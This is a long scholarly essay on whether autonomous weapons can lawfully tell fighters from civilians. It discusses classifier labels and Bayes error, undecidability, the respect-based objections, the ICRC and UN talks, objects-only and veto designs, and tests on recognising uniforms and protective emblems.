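An obvious reply to Sharkey's point about knitting patterns is that software recognises cats even though nobody has written down a complete definition of one. Developers collect n pictures x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ and search for the function f that minimises the total error, the sum of L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L measures how far an answer is from the label. The procedure requires no definition of a cat. Soldiers, too, learn to recognise the enemy partly from examples.

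The reply refutes the claim that a programmer must be able to state the rule. But the labels now take the place of the definition, so it matters who writes them and by what standard. Almost anyone can label a cat by looking at it, but that isn't true of a fighter.

The labels used to train the machine would most likely come from intelligence analysts. If the analysts work from the same drone footage that the machine will use, a label of "fighter" means only that an analyst thought the man was one. Suppose they label 1,000 videos, each showing one man, and mark 200 of the men as fighters, but only 100 of those 200 are. A model that copies the analysts perfectly will score 100% on any test that uses their labels, even though half the people it flags will be civilians.

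Military lawyers with a full file on each person would apply a better standard, but such files are scarce, and lawyers from different states would not all agree. A developer who hires lawyers from one defence ministry will build that ministry's reading of the law into the weapon, including its view on whether cooks may be targeted.

Captured membership lists and investigations after attacks come closer to facts, but they cover only people who were listed or attacked. They can also be circular, because if an army records every man it kills as a fighter, a model trained on those records will treat the army's mistakes as correct identifications.

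Even with flawless labels, a model cannot reliably identify fighters if the images don't show what distinguishes them from other people. Suppose 1,000 films each show a man carrying a rifle towards a camp, the films are alike in every way that a camera can record, and 300 of the men are fighters. The best possible model gives each man a 0.3 probability of being a fighter. Another million films would make that figure more precise but would not separate the fighters from the rest. Statisticians call the error that remains the *Bayes error*, and the only way to reduce it is to observe something else about the men.

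Learned classifiers therefore overcome Sharkey's objection for categories that competent people can label from what the machine sees, such as raised hands or a known uniform. The objection still holds for membership of an armed group whose fighters dress like their neighbours. There the problem is missing evidence more than programming, and a soldier watching the same screen faces it equally. A soldier at the camp gate is better placed because he can ask questions.

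### The argument from undecidability

Sharkey only suspected a limit in principle. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler proved that one exists, using an invented railway case. An engineer with a criminal record has written software to control a switch and handed over the source code. A robot guard must decide whether to release her. It should keep her in custody if any sequence of signals would make her program send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and otherwise let her go. The guard has all the relevant information and one of its two choices is clearly right, but no algorithm can make the right choice for every program she might have written.

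The proof builds on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running on a given input. If an algorithm A could always do this, someone could write a program A′ that reads the text of any program, uses A to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When A′ is given its own text, it runs forever if A predicts that it will stop, and stops if A predicts that it will run forever. A is wrong either way, so A cannot exist. Englert and colleagues extend this result to the guard's problem, which is to determine whether a program ever executes a particular instruction. Their result holds even if the engineer promises that her program always finishes quickly.

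A worst-case theorem like this shows that every algorithm fails on some programs, but not that anyone is likely to encounter those programs. Englert and colleagues grant that an algorithm can settle many cases, such as programs without certain kinds of loop. They call their scenario artificial and make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. A cautious robot could keep the engineer in custody whenever it failed to verify her code, which would protect the workers but would also mean detaining some honest engineers.

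Classifying a person is also a different sort of problem. The guard has to predict a program's behaviour on infinitely many possible inputs, while a targeting system receives one of finitely many. A greyscale image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. That number is huge but finite, and every function on a finite set is computable, because in principle a table could list the answer for each image. Undecidability cannot rule out such a table. But nobody knows what to write in it, and for many images no entry would always be correct, since the same picture could show a fighter on one day and a goatherd on another.

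The theorem is more relevant to checking a weapon's software. Englert and colleagues imagine a defence ministry that buys networked weapons, with many components from a single foreign company, and wants to search the code for sabotage. No program could check every possible piece of code correctly. The ministry can still refuse to buy whatever its checker fails to clear, so the theorem is a reason for strict procurement but does not show that machines cannot classify people.

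### Targeting people by profile

The British organisation Article 36 makes both claims in *Targeting People*, a 2019 policy note. It strongly doubts that anyone can encode "membership in an organised armed group", "direct participation in hostilities" or "hors de combat" in an algorithm. It argues that these categories are fluid and that applying them requires value judgements about the circumstances of each case. Detecting a firearm would not make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothes, gestures, height and location.

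This argument goes a little further than Sharkey's. A classifier that matched every past verdict might still get the next case wrong, because the law requires, in part, a fresh judgement. This matters more for some categories than others. Custom has reduced most of the judgement about surrender to a few recognised signals, but nobody has done the same for how closely a mechanic's repairs must be linked to an ambush before he counts as taking part in it.

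Supporters propose that if a weapon cannot tell civilians from fighters, its users can clear an area and control who enters, as armies do when they fence a minefield. Article 36 also worries that anyone found inside may then be expected to show that he is not a target, although the law requires the attacker to establish that he is one. It fears that such "work-arounds" would gradually weaken the presumption of civilian status for everybody.

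The fear is reasonable, and it applies to Wood's example of a stretch of front that every civilian has left. Suppose that 198 fighters remain in a cleared zone, along with an old civilian couple who refused to leave. If a weapon fires at every human shape, 99% of the people it attacks are fighters, but it also kills the couple. Clearing the zone makes the weapon's record look excellent without giving it any ability to spare someone. The law protects the couple as much as it did before the evacuation, but a commander who has announced the zone and waited a week may think otherwise.

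The second claim, which Article 36 calls "targeting people wrongly", concerns how a person comes to be killed, whoever he is. Commanders may choose not to attack even someone who fits the description of a lawful target, and Article 36 argues that the law expects them to keep exercising that discretion. An algorithm fixes the choice in advance. In an essay on the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell recalled that he once chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. A machine that correctly recognised the soldier as a lawful target would have shot him.

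A soldier who is free to spare someone out of pity may also shoot someone out of anger, and the machine's supporters count its lack of anger in its favour. They compare how often each happens. Article 36 objects to removing mercy from the process altogether, so statistics about anger cannot answer its objection.

Article 36 adds that somebody must be able to explain, briefly and intelligibly, how the sensor data led to the decision, since otherwise nobody can justify the death to the victim's family or fairly take responsibility for it. It also quotes the complaint that people "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". This description also fits much ordinary warfare, in which a radar operator sees a blip and a gunner receives a grid reference. Article 36 objects that with an autonomous weapon, no human evaluates the data before the weapon applies force.

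### Respect and killing at a distance

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to autonomous targeting, though he thinks the ethical case for it, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than most critics admit. He draws on Thomas Nagel's view that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons, and must direct violence at them for reasons that concern them. On this view, distinction does more than reduce the number of deaths. Civilians, unlike soldiers, give the enemy no reason to attack them in particular, because they take no part in the fighting. Sparrow argues that a robot cannot regard anyone as a person, so an army that lets a robot choose whom to kill fails to respect the humanity of the people it kills.

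The usual reply is that people already kill at a distance without much regard for the individual. A ship's crew that launches a cruise missile at a barracks never sees the soldiers asleep inside. If respect required attention to each person, launching the missile would be as disrespectful as using an autonomous weapon, yet few people who want to ban autonomous weapons also want to ban artillery.

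In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins ask whether the objections based on respect are distinct from worries about long-distance weapons guided by people, and they find the popular versions of these objections imperfect. They propose a different objection to autonomous weapons, based on the idea that soldiers on opposing sides have a kind of contract in which each gives up the right not to be targeted, but only to other human beings. They argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so a commander cannot pass on to it the permission that enemy soldiers have granted him.

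Both arguments are strongest if the machine does the killing, as Sparrow admits of his own. If the weapon is only a means, the commander who activates it does the killing, and his relation to his victims is much like the missile crew's. The ICRC, which wants a ban, holds that legal duties fall on people, who cannot delegate their legal judgements to a machine. That position helps accountability, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the robot is the killer.

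Sparrow's fallback argument is that respect is partly a matter of convention. In funeral customs, for example, what counts as an insult to the dead differs between societies, but it is a real insult where people understand it as one. If most people think it degrading to be killed by a machine, an army that kills people this way expresses contempt for them. According to Article 36, soldiers and the public both give disrespect for human dignity as one of their main reasons for opposing these weapons. This argument depends on attitudes, which could change if the weapons became common.

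One difference between an autonomous weapon and the missile does not depend on convention. With the missile, someone decided that the people in that barracks, on that night, were a target. When an autonomous weapon searches a valley for a week, nobody makes that decision about the particular man it finds on the fourth day. This is a difference of degree, because a gunner who shells a wood does not judge each man in it either, and it shrinks as the area and duration of the search shrink. The objection is therefore much stronger against a weapon that searches a wide area for days than against one that a commander releases over a trench for two minutes.

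A ban based on respect would also lead to more civilian deaths if Arkin is right that robots would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Many of the people it spared from an undignified death would be combatants whom the enemy could lawfully kill in some other way. Sparrow and those who agree with him need to say how many more civilian deaths they would accept to uphold the principle. They can avoid the question for now by disputing Arkin's prediction, but they would then be relying on the first claim again.

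### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies on both claims. The ICRC (2022) recommended ruling out the use of autonomous weapons against human beings, both on ethical grounds "to safeguard humanity" and to uphold the rules that protect civilians and combatants who are out of the fight. On 25 August 2026, its president and the UN Secretary-General called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" in a joint appeal published by the ICRC.

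The ICRC's legal argument is mostly practical. Its working paper for the Geneva talks finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, whether of civilians or of wounded and surrendering soldiers. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, gave one reason in an interview reported in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*: a combatant may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. A machine that could recognise surrender and wounds would avoid this problem, so the argument is a version of the first claim, and better classifiers would weaken it.

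Two further reasons in the working paper do not depend on the classifier's accuracy. Police forces might acquire weapons built for war, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire these weapons, and accurate target recognition would, if anything, make them more dangerous when used for murder.

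The ICRC and Article 36 both cite earlier weapons bans as precedents. Anti-personnel landmines are the closest in how they work, since a mine is a simple autonomous weapon whose target profile is a weight on a plate. But ICRC lawyers explain the mine ban by the indiscriminate effects of mines, and that reasoning would not cover a weapon that distinguished people well. Blinding lasers are a better precedent for the second claim, because states banned them before they were in wide use, even though a soldier can aim a laser precisely at a combatant. But that ban concerns the injury the weapon inflicts. None of these precedents prohibits a weapon because of how it selects people if it selects them correctly.

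### Weapons that target people in the UN talks

By the end of 2026 states had not agreed to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the Geneva expert group (GGE on LAWS), prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which existing law already forbids, but did not prohibit using them to attack combatants. Its list of measures that states "should" take included restricting these weapons to "military objects", which might have kept people out of their target profiles.

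According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants at a January 2026 consultation asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people. The ICRC complained in its working paper that the July 2026 draft contained no such ban and had dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch also asked for the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, but its priority was to start treaty negotiations, and it said this change could wait until then.

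The final text, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September, was weaker still. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that cut the reference to ethical considerations and narrowed the scope from international law in general to the law of war. The text now omits the grounds for two arguments for a ban on targeting people, since the argument from respect is ethical and the worry about police use rests on human rights law.

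Governments also disagree about whether any new rule is needed. At a preparatory meeting that month, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could bring humanitarian advantages, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

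In October a resolution calling for negotiations won 163 votes at the UN General Assembly. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and that China was among nine abstentions. The review conference in November works by consensus, so a majority could not decide the matter there. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations. The conference only gave the expert group two more years.

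In October, 163 states voted for negotiations, but the vote does not show how many of them would support a ban on targeting people. Anews reports that the ICRC was still asking for that ban on the day the conference closed.

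## The case for limited use: objects, uniforms and protective signs only

Some people who doubt that a machine can recognise a combatant would still trust it to recognise a warship. They have proposed three versions of a limit on what a machine may classify. The first lets machines attack weapons and vehicles but never people. The second also allows attacks on people in uniform in places that civilians have left. The third allows a machine only to call off an attack when it detects something the law protects.

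### Machines that target machines

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 briefing, the US Navy engineer John Canning argued that large numbers of armed robots would be unaffordable because a person had to approve every shot to avoid accidental killings, so each robot needed its own operator. He proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". A robot would find and destroy the enemy's weapons by itself, and an operator would take control whenever the target was a person.

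Canning noted that the US military had for decades used such weapons, which target munitions or the systems that launch them, but not the people operating those systems. The CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979 to 2000, detected submarines by sound, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo. Phalanx guns shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and Patriot batteries can intercept missiles without human intervention.

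The rule mostly removes the need for the machine to decide which category a person belongs to. An enemy tank is normally a lawful target whoever drives it, so the machine needn't establish whether the driver enlisted or what he intends. Tanks, submarines and military radars are also unlike most things civilians own. Even Sparrow, who objects to autonomous targeting, accepts that existing systems can reliably tell military from civilian objects in submarine warfare, air combat and fire against artillery. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* uses air combat to argue that autonomous weapons do not inevitably break the law.

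Attacks on military objects still kill people. A tank has a crew of three or four, and a warship may carry several hundred. Canning called such deaths a secondary consequence of attacking the weapon. He also quoted a military lawyer who said that in many situations there is no legal difference between targeting a gun and targeting the person holding it. Anyone who thinks it disrespectful to kill a person because he matches a sensor profile has little reason to object less when the profile matches his tank. Limiting attacks to objects is easier to defend as a way to reduce mistakes, since civilians seldom drive tanks.

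Targeting the weapon can also let its crew survive by abandoning it. Canning wanted robots to warn the enemy crew before destroying its weapon, and to use non-lethal devices to drive the crew away from it.

Limiting an autonomous system to objects works less well for rifles. A rifle's legal status depends on whose it is and what that person uses it for, so a system allowed to destroy rifles would still have to classify the person carrying one. It would also have to hit the rifle without hitting the person.

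Lin, Bekey and Abney call Canning's idea a "workaround" in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report for the US Navy. They repeat Sharkey's worry that a robot might mistake a child's ice cream cone for a weapon, in which case the rule would only postpone the problem of telling people apart. They still think the idea deserves further study because it adds a layer of protection.

Canning's briefing also contains an exception that could undo much of the rule. He expected robots to draw fire, and he would let them "kill the source" because whoever shot at them had already shown hostile intent. With rifle fire, killing the source would usually mean killing a person.

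The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* suggests a narrower rule, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. This would exclude objects that become targets through their use, such as a farmhouse that serves as a command post. In its position paper, the ICRC argues that the status of such objects depends on subtle cues that a general target profile handles badly. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give the example of software that looks for temporary command centres and may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity if its training data do not reflect local religious customs.

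Even a tank or warship is not always a lawful target. Sparrow mentions old tanks in playgrounds, foreign warships passing through an enemy's waters, and ships so badly holed that the whole crew is busy keeping them afloat. Such a sinking ship threatens nobody, but it may look the same on radar as one that can still fight.

### Uniformed soldiers in places without civilians

A rule that allows autonomous attacks only on objects such as tanks is little use to an army that wants to attack infantry. Lin and colleagues suggest confining combat robots, at least at first, to "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting that civilians can be presumed to have fled. They add that these areas could serve as a training ground for correcting faults in early models.

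Limiting where a weapon is used makes its performance easier to predict. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that a rifle jams less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp. A classifier that performs well in a dry training area may do badly in a snowy wood, so a commander needs test results from conditions like those where the weapon will be used.

Clearing an area reduces the number of civilians whom a faulty classifier could hit, but some may stay behind or come back. A weapon that fires only at people in enemy uniform would also protect those civilians, such as the old couple who refused to leave their cleared zone, unless it misread their clothes. Bruun and Bo warn that the risk of misidentification is especially high when fighters wear no uniform, because the target profile then has to rely on assumptions about hostile behaviour.

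Lin and colleagues do not rely on uniforms to identify combatants when they discuss guarding a perimeter. They would allow armed sentry robots there if everyone knew that trespassers would be presumed to be enemy combatants, and if barriers kept out people such as a wandering child. They compare the risk with that of using guard dogs to protect property.

The comparison with a dog understates the robot's danger, since most dog bites are not fatal and a handler can call the dog off. Presuming that a trespasser is a combatant also reverses the legal presumption of civilian status. A shepherd who wandered in would have no good way to rebut it, because no recognised gesture identifies a person as a civilian. He could raise his hands if he knew the robot was there, but a well-designed robot would then treat him as a surrendering soldier.

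An army that announces a zone can instead require its robot to hold fire there unless it detects the enemy's uniform. People who stray into the zone then do not have to prove they are civilians. The disadvantage for the army is that the robot will ignore a saboteur in civilian clothes. Commanders may therefore want to relax the uniform requirement, and they could use the announcement of the zone as an excuse.

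Neither limit protects soldiers who are out of the fight. Suppose forty uniformed soldiers are in a trench after a bombardment, and twelve are too badly wounded to defend themselves. A weapon that recognises uniforms perfectly but nothing else will attack all forty, so 30% of its targets will be people the law protects.

Sparrow doubts that restricting the area of operation makes wounded or surrendering forces any easier to identify, since a computer may be unable to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush. In 2016 he thought only human-level AI could make such judgements. Machines now interpret scenes much better, but they still get little information from a motionless body seen from above.

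### A machine that can only call off an attack

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a system they call minimally-just AI, or MinAI. People choose the target and order the attack, and the weapon cannot choose a target of its own. It then checks the target area for items on a short, fixed list: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, signals of surrender, and signs that people are out of the fight. If it finds one that the attack's planners did not expect, it aborts the attack and logs the reason.

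Arkin's ethical governor can also block attacks, but it has to reason about proportionality and the rules of engagement. Galliott and Scholz think this complexity creates more chances for fatal errors. MinAI also avoids much of Sharkey's objection to the governor, because a missile can abort a strike on a field hospital by recognising a red cross, without having to work out who is a combatant.

MinAI's mistakes also have different consequences from those of a targeting function:

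| | Acts when it should not | Fails to act when it should |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeting function** | It attacks a protected person | A lawful target escapes |
| **Veto** | It calls off a lawful attack | An attack that people ordered goes ahead and harms a protected person |

A targeting function can mistakenly kill someone who would otherwise have lived. If a veto mistakenly blocks an attack, the army can often try again. If the veto fails to block an attack that it should have stopped, someone may die, but the same attack would have happened without the veto. Adding a veto to an existing weapon therefore does not directly endanger protected people, provided that users behave as they did before and that the blocked attacks were not protecting anyone. The second condition fails if, for example, the veto wrongly stops a strike on a mortar crew that is shelling a village, because the crew can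 then keep shelling the villagers.

A system with a veto can also look for children, who are not on Galliott and Scholz's list. Lin and colleagues imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors detect many children through the walls, and it refuses. They ask whether the commander should defer to the robot, which may have better information about the house, and who is responsible for the outcome. They also ask whether armies that let robots refuse orders would have to let soldiers refuse more orders too.

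The short list makes MinAI feasible but leaves most civilians unprotected. The man guarding goats displays no emblem and has no reason to surrender. One incident that Galliott and Scholz say MinAI might prevent is a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. A weapon that looked only for the items on their list would not detect the train.

The veto applies only to unexpected signs because enemies might paint a red cross on an ammunition store. If the planners already know about the cross and have decided that it is a trick, the weapon ignores it. MinAI can therefore prevent an attack on a hospital that the planners overlooked, but it would ignore the cross on a real hospital if they had wrongly judged that cross to be fake.

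*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a related tool, Athena AI, which an Australian company developed with government funding. It looks for protected symbols and for signs of surrender and injury, then alerts an operator that the person or object is not a lawful target. It also tries to identify "non-combatants" in general, which raises the problem of recognising civilians again. Scholz and a member of the company co-wrote the paper, which describes workshops, a 70-page legal and ethical framework and plans for testing, but gives no error rates.

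### More attacks, and silence taken as clearance

A veto may change how its users behave. Commanders may order riskier attacks because they expect the weapon to abort if something is wrong. Operators may take the absence of an alert to mean that nobody protected is present. Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, themselves list complacency and the transfer of responsibility among MinAI's possible consequences.

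Suppose an army orders 100 attacks, and without a veto ten of them would hit protected people by mistake. A third of such mistakes involve a sign on the veto's list, and the veto detects 90% of those signs, so it stops three of the ten mistaken attacks. Assuming it never raises a false alarm, the risk that an attack it doesn't stop is a mistake is about 7%, down from 10% without the veto. An operator who treats the lack of an alarm as clearance is therefore relying on very weak evidence, even though the manufacturer can truthfully advertise 90% detection.

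If the army grows more confident and orders 120 attacks, and its planners check less carefully, so that 12% are mistakes, it will order about 14 mistaken attacks. The veto stops about four and leaves ten, as many as before the army had it. In general, if a veto stops a fraction *d* of mistaken attacks, its benefit disappears once users order 1/(1 − *d*) times as many mistaken attacks. That is 1.4 times as many if *d* is 0.3, and ten times as many if *d* is 0.9. The objection is therefore much stronger against a veto that covers few kinds of mistake than against one that catches nearly all mistakes.

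There is little direct evidence on how users would respond. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) argues that military AI has been correlated with more civilian casualties, although its supporters promised fewer. But that claim concerns military AI in general, and a correlation doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

Designers can reduce the danger by having the screen show alerts but never the word "clear", and by having planners finish their own checks before they see the veto's result. Roberson and colleagues want operators trained to know when to trust Athena AI and when to cross-check it. However, the tool is partly meant to reduce operators' workload, which includes checking.

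A veto would also be more likely to miss some civilians than others. Bruun and Bo note that software may fail to detect people in wheelchairs if its training data contain too few of them. Someone who treated the absence of a veto as clearance would put those people at greater risk.

### Who has adopted these limits

Armed forces already follow something close to the objects-only rule in most of their use of autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC also reports that these constraints have recently tended to loosen. The UN talks have not turned this practice into a rule, so armed forces can abandon it.

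The treaty closest to Canning's rule is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. It covers only one simple kind of autonomous weapon. The United States never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left.

American policy treats equipment and people differently but does not ban weapons that target people. A 2012 Department of Defense directive let supervised autonomous weapons defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Its 2023 replacement, which the think tank CNAS (2023) annotated, keeps a similar distinction. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that several kinds of supervised defensive weapon do not need approval from senior officials if they engage "materiel targets",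 meaning equipment.

An autonomous weapon that selects people does not qualify for those exemptions, but senior officials can still approve it. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Pentagon official Michael Horowitz as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the revision made an armed robot dog easier to develop, because supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment are now exempt from the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) treats the directive as still in force.

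The veto has made less progress. Australia has funded Athena AI, but that tool warns an operator and cannot stop a weapon. No treaty requires weapons to be able to recognise protected objects and abort an attack, though Galliott and Scholz hoped this ability would become a recommended standard in the legal reviews that states carry out before adopting a new weapon.

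## Clothing, emblems and signs of surrender

Soldiers wear uniforms, ambulances carry red crosses, and people who want to surrender raise their hands, all so that an enemy can recognise them from a distance. These signs should be easier for a machine to identify than a person's role in an armed group. How conclusive a sign is depends on whether it gives someone a legal status or is only evidence of it.

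### Uniforms

Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 lists who becomes a prisoner of war on capture. Members of militias and resistance movements qualify only if their group has a responsible commander, wears a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, carries its arms openly and follows the laws of war. The sign need not be a full uniform, and an armband may be enough.

Additional Protocol I relaxed these conditions in 1977. Article 44(3) requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack. Where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, as it may for guerrillas, a fighter keeps his combatant status if he carries his arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack. The United States never ratified the Protocol, and this article was one of its main objections. Under the relaxed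 rule, the only visible sign may appear minutes before the shooting starts. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that arms carried openly are not always easy to see, so a camera may miss even that sign.

Both articles mainly concern how a captor must treat a prisoner. An infantryman who fights in jeans may lose prisoner-of-war status, but he is still a lawful target. A hunter in surplus camouflage is still a civilian, and the law protects an army doctor even if she wears the same uniform as riflemen.

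How reliably clothing identifies a lawful target depends on who else wears it. If 500 people in uniform hold a stretch of front, 15 of them medics, and five civilians nearby wear camouflage jackets, then 485 of the 505 people in military dress, or 96%, are lawful targets, ignoring the wounded. In a town behind the front where 40 soldiers and 60 civilians wear such jackets, the share is at most 40%.

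Uniforms are meant to distinguish combatants from civilians, but armies design combat dress to be hard to see. Enemies may also wear similar patterns. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have wrapped coloured tape round their arms and helmets to tell friend from foe.

### Emblems and surrender

The red cross, the red crescent and the red crystal, a diamond-shaped frame without religious associations, mark medical services and certain humanitarian operations. *Conceive, standardize, integrate* (D'Cunha, 2024) explains that the emblem signals protection that the law gives to those services. Painting the emblem on an ammunition truck therefore gives the truck no legal protection. A field hospital keeps its protection if its commander covers the emblem to avoid revealing the unit's position, but an attacker is then more likely to hit it by mistake.

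Signs of surrender come closest to creating the status they indicate, because Article 41 requires a soldier to express his surrender clearly. He can lay down his weapon and raise his hands, say that he surrenders, or show a white flag, though a white flag can also be a request to talk. Tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out, according to *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015). Like uniforms and emblems, these signs can be missing or misleading.

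| Sign | Someone with the status but not the sign | Someone with the sign but not the status |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy uniform, as a sign of a lawful target | A soldier in civilian clothes | A medic, or a civilian in surplus camouflage |
| Red cross, crescent or crystal, as a sign of medical protection | A medic who has taken off her armband | The driver of an ammunition truck painted with a red cross |
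| Raised hands or a white flag, as a sign of being out of the fight | A soldier too badly wounded to move | A soldier who raises a white flag and keeps shooting |

Soldiers will respect these signs only if they can usually trust them. Article 37 therefore bans *perfidy*, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law protects someone and then betraying that trust. The standard examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian in order to attack. Ordinary deception, such as camouflage and decoys, is lawful. A separate rule forbids soldiers from wearing the enemy's uniform while attacking.

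### Tests on uniforms

*Bombs, Bots* claims that machines can already recognise uniforms, citing a 2016 think-tank report and a 2020 law article. An earlier paper, *Military personnel recognition system using texture, colour, and SURF features* (2014), describes a program that assigned people to the army, navy or air force by their camouflage, cap and badge. Everyone it sorted was in uniform, so it never had to distinguish soldiers from other people.

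Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, tested a more demanding task. They trained a detector on a public collection of 26,315 pictures with labels for twelve kinds of object, including "soldier", "camouflage soldier" and "civilian", and held back 1,396 pictures for the final test. They measured average precision for each class, which combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its finds that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The detector scored 94.3 for soldiers, 93.5 for camouflaged soldiers and 87.2 for civilians, its lowest score for any class except trenches.

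Civilians may have scored lower because they share no common appearance, but the test cannot confirm this. Average precision also does not distinguish between overlooking a civilian and labelling one a soldier, and only the second mistake would make the civilian a target. The labels presumably record what people looked like, since a photograph cannot prove that someone has enlisted. Al-Omari and colleagues ran the software on a powerful workstation card and say they would have to compress it to run on a drone. They give no results by distance and report no field trial.

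The choice of images in a dataset can make soldiers and civilians easier to tell apart. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, June 2026) describes a collection of 7,985 images of tanks, drones, soldiers and other people, mostly seen from above. Few pictures of soldiers taken by military drones are public, so the 982 original soldier images came from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The civilian images came from an online image library, and the instructions for building the collection call for civilians who are visually distinct from the soldiers.

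A model trained on these images reached a mean score of 89.6 across the four classes, perhaps partly by distinguishing game graphics from photographs. The images also leave out people like the hunter in camouflage, whom a weapon would be most likely to kill by mistake.

Other recent work does not address whether a system can tell combatants from civilians. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) used a new military dataset with small and partly hidden objects, which is closer to real conditions, but sorted everything into "person" and "vehicle". It put tanks and buses in the same class so that models trained on civilian pictures could be included. Hwang and Ma (2026), in *Military camouflaged object detection with deep learning using dataset development and combination*, report a lack of research on detecting military camouflage.

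These results make it plausible that software can recognise a known uniform in a clear picture, but they do not include an error rate that a commander could use for a given enemy at a given distance in bad weather.

### Seeing a red cross

A red cross is a simple shape in a standard colour, which image recognition handles well. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) ran a standard open-source detector on video of a mobile military hospital. It detected the tents and trucks and the red crosses on them. They present this as an example and do not measure how often the detector fails.

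Devitt and colleagues argue that software that detects protective emblems could have prevented real attacks. In 2015 American forces struck a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Afghanistan, and the Saudi-led coalition hit several hospitals in Yemen. Devitt and colleagues say that these hospitals had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent, and that the attackers mistook them for military targets. Most of the Yemeni cases, like the Afghan one, involved targets identified at short notice, so crews had little time to consult the list of protected sites. A program that checks every frame for an emblem would be useful in such cases, provided the emblem is visible in the frame.

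At night, an autonomous system that relies on a thermal camera may not detect a protective emblem. Thermal cameras detect differences in temperature, not colour, so a red cross painted on a white background does not show up. Many of the features that distinguish one army's uniform from another's should be invisible for the same reason.

*Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (Loye, 1997) describes how the Red Cross tested crosses made from adhesive tape that looks colder or warmer than its background. In March 1995, a helicopter crew had difficulty identifying crosses of 1.3 square metres on a lifeboat in continuous rain and under thick cloud. That November, an aircraft flew over four flags on a roof, from two to ten metres across, and its thermal camera detected the crosses by day and by night. Larger crosses were easier to see, and dew on the tape made them fainter.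 Cameras have improved since, but an emblem worn by a medic must be much smaller than these flags.

The range at which a weapon can recognise a passive sign also limits its time to react. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, in *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024), put that range at roughly 100 metres, which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers in five seconds and a missile flying at 250 metres per second covers in 0.4 seconds. They propose that hospitals broadcast their status by radio or radar, which could give an incoming missile up to 30 seconds' notice. The missile would check the hospital's code and position against a database, exchange a second signal with a tag on the building, and turn away.

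An annex to the Protocol already provides for light, radio and electronic signals, according to *Distinctive or protective emblems, signs and signals* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. The Red Cross is also working on a "digital emblem". The ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse* (2026) compares using old and new signs together to ships' use of both lighthouses and electronic charts.

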